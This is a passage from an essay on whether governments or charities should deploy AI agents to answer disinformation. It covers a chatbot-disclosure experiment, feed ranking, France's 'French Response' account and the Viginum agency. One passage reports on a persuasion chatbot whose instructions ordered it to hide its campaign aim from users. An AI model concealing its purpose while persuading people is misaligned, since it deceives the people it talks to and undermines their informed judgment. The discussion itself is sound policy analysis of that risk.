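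A defensive agent would have to disclose both its use of AI and who was behind it, which tells readers roughly what it is for. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested what happens when people learn a chatbot's purpose (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants were told | Average change in support, on a 100-point scale |
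|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| That, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect, perhaps because nearly everyone had already guessed that they were talking to a chatbot. Even among people who saw no label, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had talked to one. Such guessing can't explain the result Gallegos and colleagues got, since only 31 percent of their unlabelled group thought AI had written the message.

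Disclosing the purpose halved the effect. It also made participants judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think governments using such chatbots might face this reaction too. In the contest model, if both sides pay the same price per post, a side whose posts count for half as much as its rival's gets a third of the attention, which is a serious handicap but still leaves it with considerable influence.

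The handicap of open labelling might be smaller than the experiment suggests. The disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide its aim, so participants also learned that someone had meant to deceive them. An openly labelled defender would have no such order to reveal. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's purpose from the effect of learning about the concealment, because everyone who learned one also learned the other. It also didn't test how people react when the sponsor is a government they distrust, which could increase the handicap.

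### Does outrage win on every platform?

How far outrage spreads depends partly on the formula that ranks posts. Suppose a platform shows two posts to 100 people who favour vaccination and 100 sceptics. Marta's story about the sick children gets 50 likes, all from sceptics, and 30 furious comments from people who favour vaccination. The hospital's statement gets 20 likes from each group. If the feed ranks posts by total reactions, Marta's story leads by 80 to 40. If it instead counts only the likes from whichever group liked the post less, the hospital's statement leads by 20 to 0.

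The second feed is a crude form of bridging and has the same weakness as Community Notes. If the sceptics refuse to like the hospital's statement, both posts score zero. A change in ranking can take away the reward for outrage without rewarding accurate answers.

Discounting fake engagement, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest, would not deal with people who are sincerely angry or paid to post. Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the false video about James Talarico, used to rely on bots to spread its stories. A French official quoted in The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) says it now pays cooperating accounts by the click. Some of the advantage also comes from readers, who would probably keep sharing shocking stories with friends even if a feed simply showed the newest posts first.

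Honest posts can also attract attention without outrage. The French foreign ministry has tried jokes.

### French Response

In September 2025 the ministry opened an account on X called French Response to answer false claims about France. Unlike the covert French accounts in the Central African Republic, it openly represents the state against real opponents on a live platform, but it does not automate its arguments. In a written question titled *French Response*, the member of parliament Guiniot (2025) wrote that the ministry had said at the start that part of the work would be automated, and asked how much. In May 2026 the ministry's head of communications, Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens, told a parliamentary committee that the ministry was using AI mainly to monitor and detect attacks (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026).

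The account's first post answered the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, who had claimed that Hamas left hostage talks because France planned to recognise a Palestinian state. The post gave a timeline showing that Israeli officials had reported the talks' collapse before the French announcement. Other replies rely mostly on wit. When a Fox News presenter called President Emmanuel Macron short-sighted over Greenland, the account suggested that he might instead be well informed: "Colonialism doesn't work—trust us."

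French Response had its closest encounter with an influence operation in February 2026, when a pro-Russian account called "Loetitia" shared a video of doctored emails linking Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *France's 'French Response' uses memes and sarcasm to fight disinformation on X* that French Response replied that AI had made the images, that the article cited as proof did not exist and that Russian networks were spreading the story.

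By May, French Response had more than 200,000 followers. The ministry estimates that its posts get about 15 million impressions a week, where an impression is one display of a post on someone's screen. At that rate, the account would take 13 weeks to match the 194 million views that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, counted for 20 false claims Storm-1516 spread in France over 14 months. But the two audiences may hardly overlap, since Lebrun-Damiens said the account's readers are mostly foreign, as the ministry intends. Impressions also count the same follower again for each post they see.

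There is little evidence of an effect. Lebrun-Damiens said some people had withdrawn posts after a reply but gave no figures. The published numbers do not measure what people believe.

The evidence for exposing a fake quickly is somewhat better. The Epstein story carried the name and photograph of Victor Cousin, a reporter at *Le Parisien*, and had more than a million views by the time its website went down later that day. Viginum, the French agency that investigates foreign manipulation online, publicised the fake so fast that, in Cousin's view, news coverage focused on the detection instead of the accusation. This is Cousin's judgement of a single case, and it concerns journalists rather than people on X.

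The ministry also hopes to deter attacks, and says its irony is meant to calm disputes. Attacks have not obviously declined. Viginum detected over 150 foreign operations in the year or so to April 2026, more than twice as many as in the previous 18 months. But much of the later period came before French Response could have had any influence, and The Economist connects the attacks to Macron's statements on Ukraine and rearmament. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if France had not responded. In October 2026 Macron accused Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu of passing on false information about violence in France, and the ministry answered on social media with figures, as RTL's *Violences du 17 octobre* (2026) reports.

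French Response would not satisfy the conditions in the *Science* article. Rubio and the Fox presenter were speaking under their own names, so there was no hidden campaign to detect or verify. Viginum comes much closer, although it finds and exposes operations rather than arguing against them. It investigates only when a case meets four criteria: a foreign actor, plainly false or misleading content, artificial or automated distribution, and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. An independent committee reviews its work and publishes a yearly report.

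The account also depends on X, whose owner, Elon Musk, is one of its opponents. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running harassment campaigns against European leaders by exploiting X's power to amplify posts, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). Hénin and Berjon (2026) point out in *C’est à l’Etat d’investir des plateformes Web saines* that Musk could make French Response invisible whenever he liked. They want the state to build an audience on decentralised networks such as Bluesky. Officials have objected that few people use them. An agent meant to protect readers on X also can't do so from another network.

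### Should anyone build them?

Supporters can first point to speed. A fake can collect a million views in a day, and a model can answer it in every thread and every language, which a handful of civil servants can't do. Lebrun-Damiens put Russia's yearly spending on propaganda at two billion euros or more, against a budget of 16 million for his whole department, so France will not win by hiring more writers. The ministry's spokesman, Pascal Confavreux, says that "you can't win the information war if you don't fight the battle". Silence also favours one side, because the parent reading about the vaccination van then sees only Marta's version.

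Critics reply that many influence campaigns are not worth answering. In the summer of 2026 pro-Russian operators targeted several likely candidates for the French presidency. Their fakes got wide press coverage, but RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) reports that very few people had seen them directly. An agent that answered every such post would have shown the accusations to readers who would otherwise never have seen them. Ruslan Trad of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, also warns that a state that copies its opponents' trolling may end up looking like them.

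Supporters can accept both points and ask for plainer, less frequent replies. An agent could wait until a claim had reached a certain number of readers, then reply only once. This would reduce the noise, but the reply would come after the claim had done some damage.

The objection about state power is harder to answer. Whoever runs the agents decides what counts as manipulation, and Schroeder and colleagues observe that domestic politicians are often among its most prolific sources. The governments that most need an independent overseer are the least likely to appoint one. A government could also intimidate critics without deleting their comments, by having an official agent reply to each one within a minute.

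The French case already contains a milder version of this dispute. In June 2026, two members of parliament from the left-wing opposition party La France insoumise alleged that influencers working with the account were attacking their party. Lachaud made the allegation in *Recours à des influenceurs dans le cadre de la cellule « French Response »*, and Saintoul in *Influenceur "French Response"*. Both relied at least partly on the influencers' public posts, and neither showed that the ministry had asked for the attacks. Saintoul also doubted that a state account could convince people who no longer trust public institutions, and those are the readers a defender would most like to reach.

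Defenders of the French system could answer that Viginum exposed an operation against that same party during the 2026 local elections and traced it to a private company in Israel, so a state body with clear criteria evidently can protect the government's opponents. The system's critics could point out that Viginum's mandate covers only foreign actors, so it would have no authority to investigate if a ministry used its own agents against the government's domestic critics.

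They could add that the uses of such tools tend to expand. Eight months after the launch of French Response, Lebrun-Damiens told the committee that the ministry wanted to shape the information environment, no longer only to react. Schroeder and colleagues would also let defensive agents act before a campaign begins, when there is no false claim yet to check them against.

A charity or a university could run the agents instead of a ministry. It would have no police and less reason to protect the government, although a funder might have interests of its own. It would still need a rule for when to reply, and here the safeguards conflict with the need to reply quickly. The health authority can find out in minutes whether the hospital has admitted any sick children, but investigators could take weeks to establish that Marta belongs to an influence operation, and by then her readers will have gone.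 If the agent has to wait for a verified campaign, it will usually reply too late. If a false claim is enough, it will also answer real parents who have heard a rumour and are frightened. The second rule could be acceptable to the charity if its agent posted the hospital's statement once, under the charity's name, and accused nobody of being a bot.
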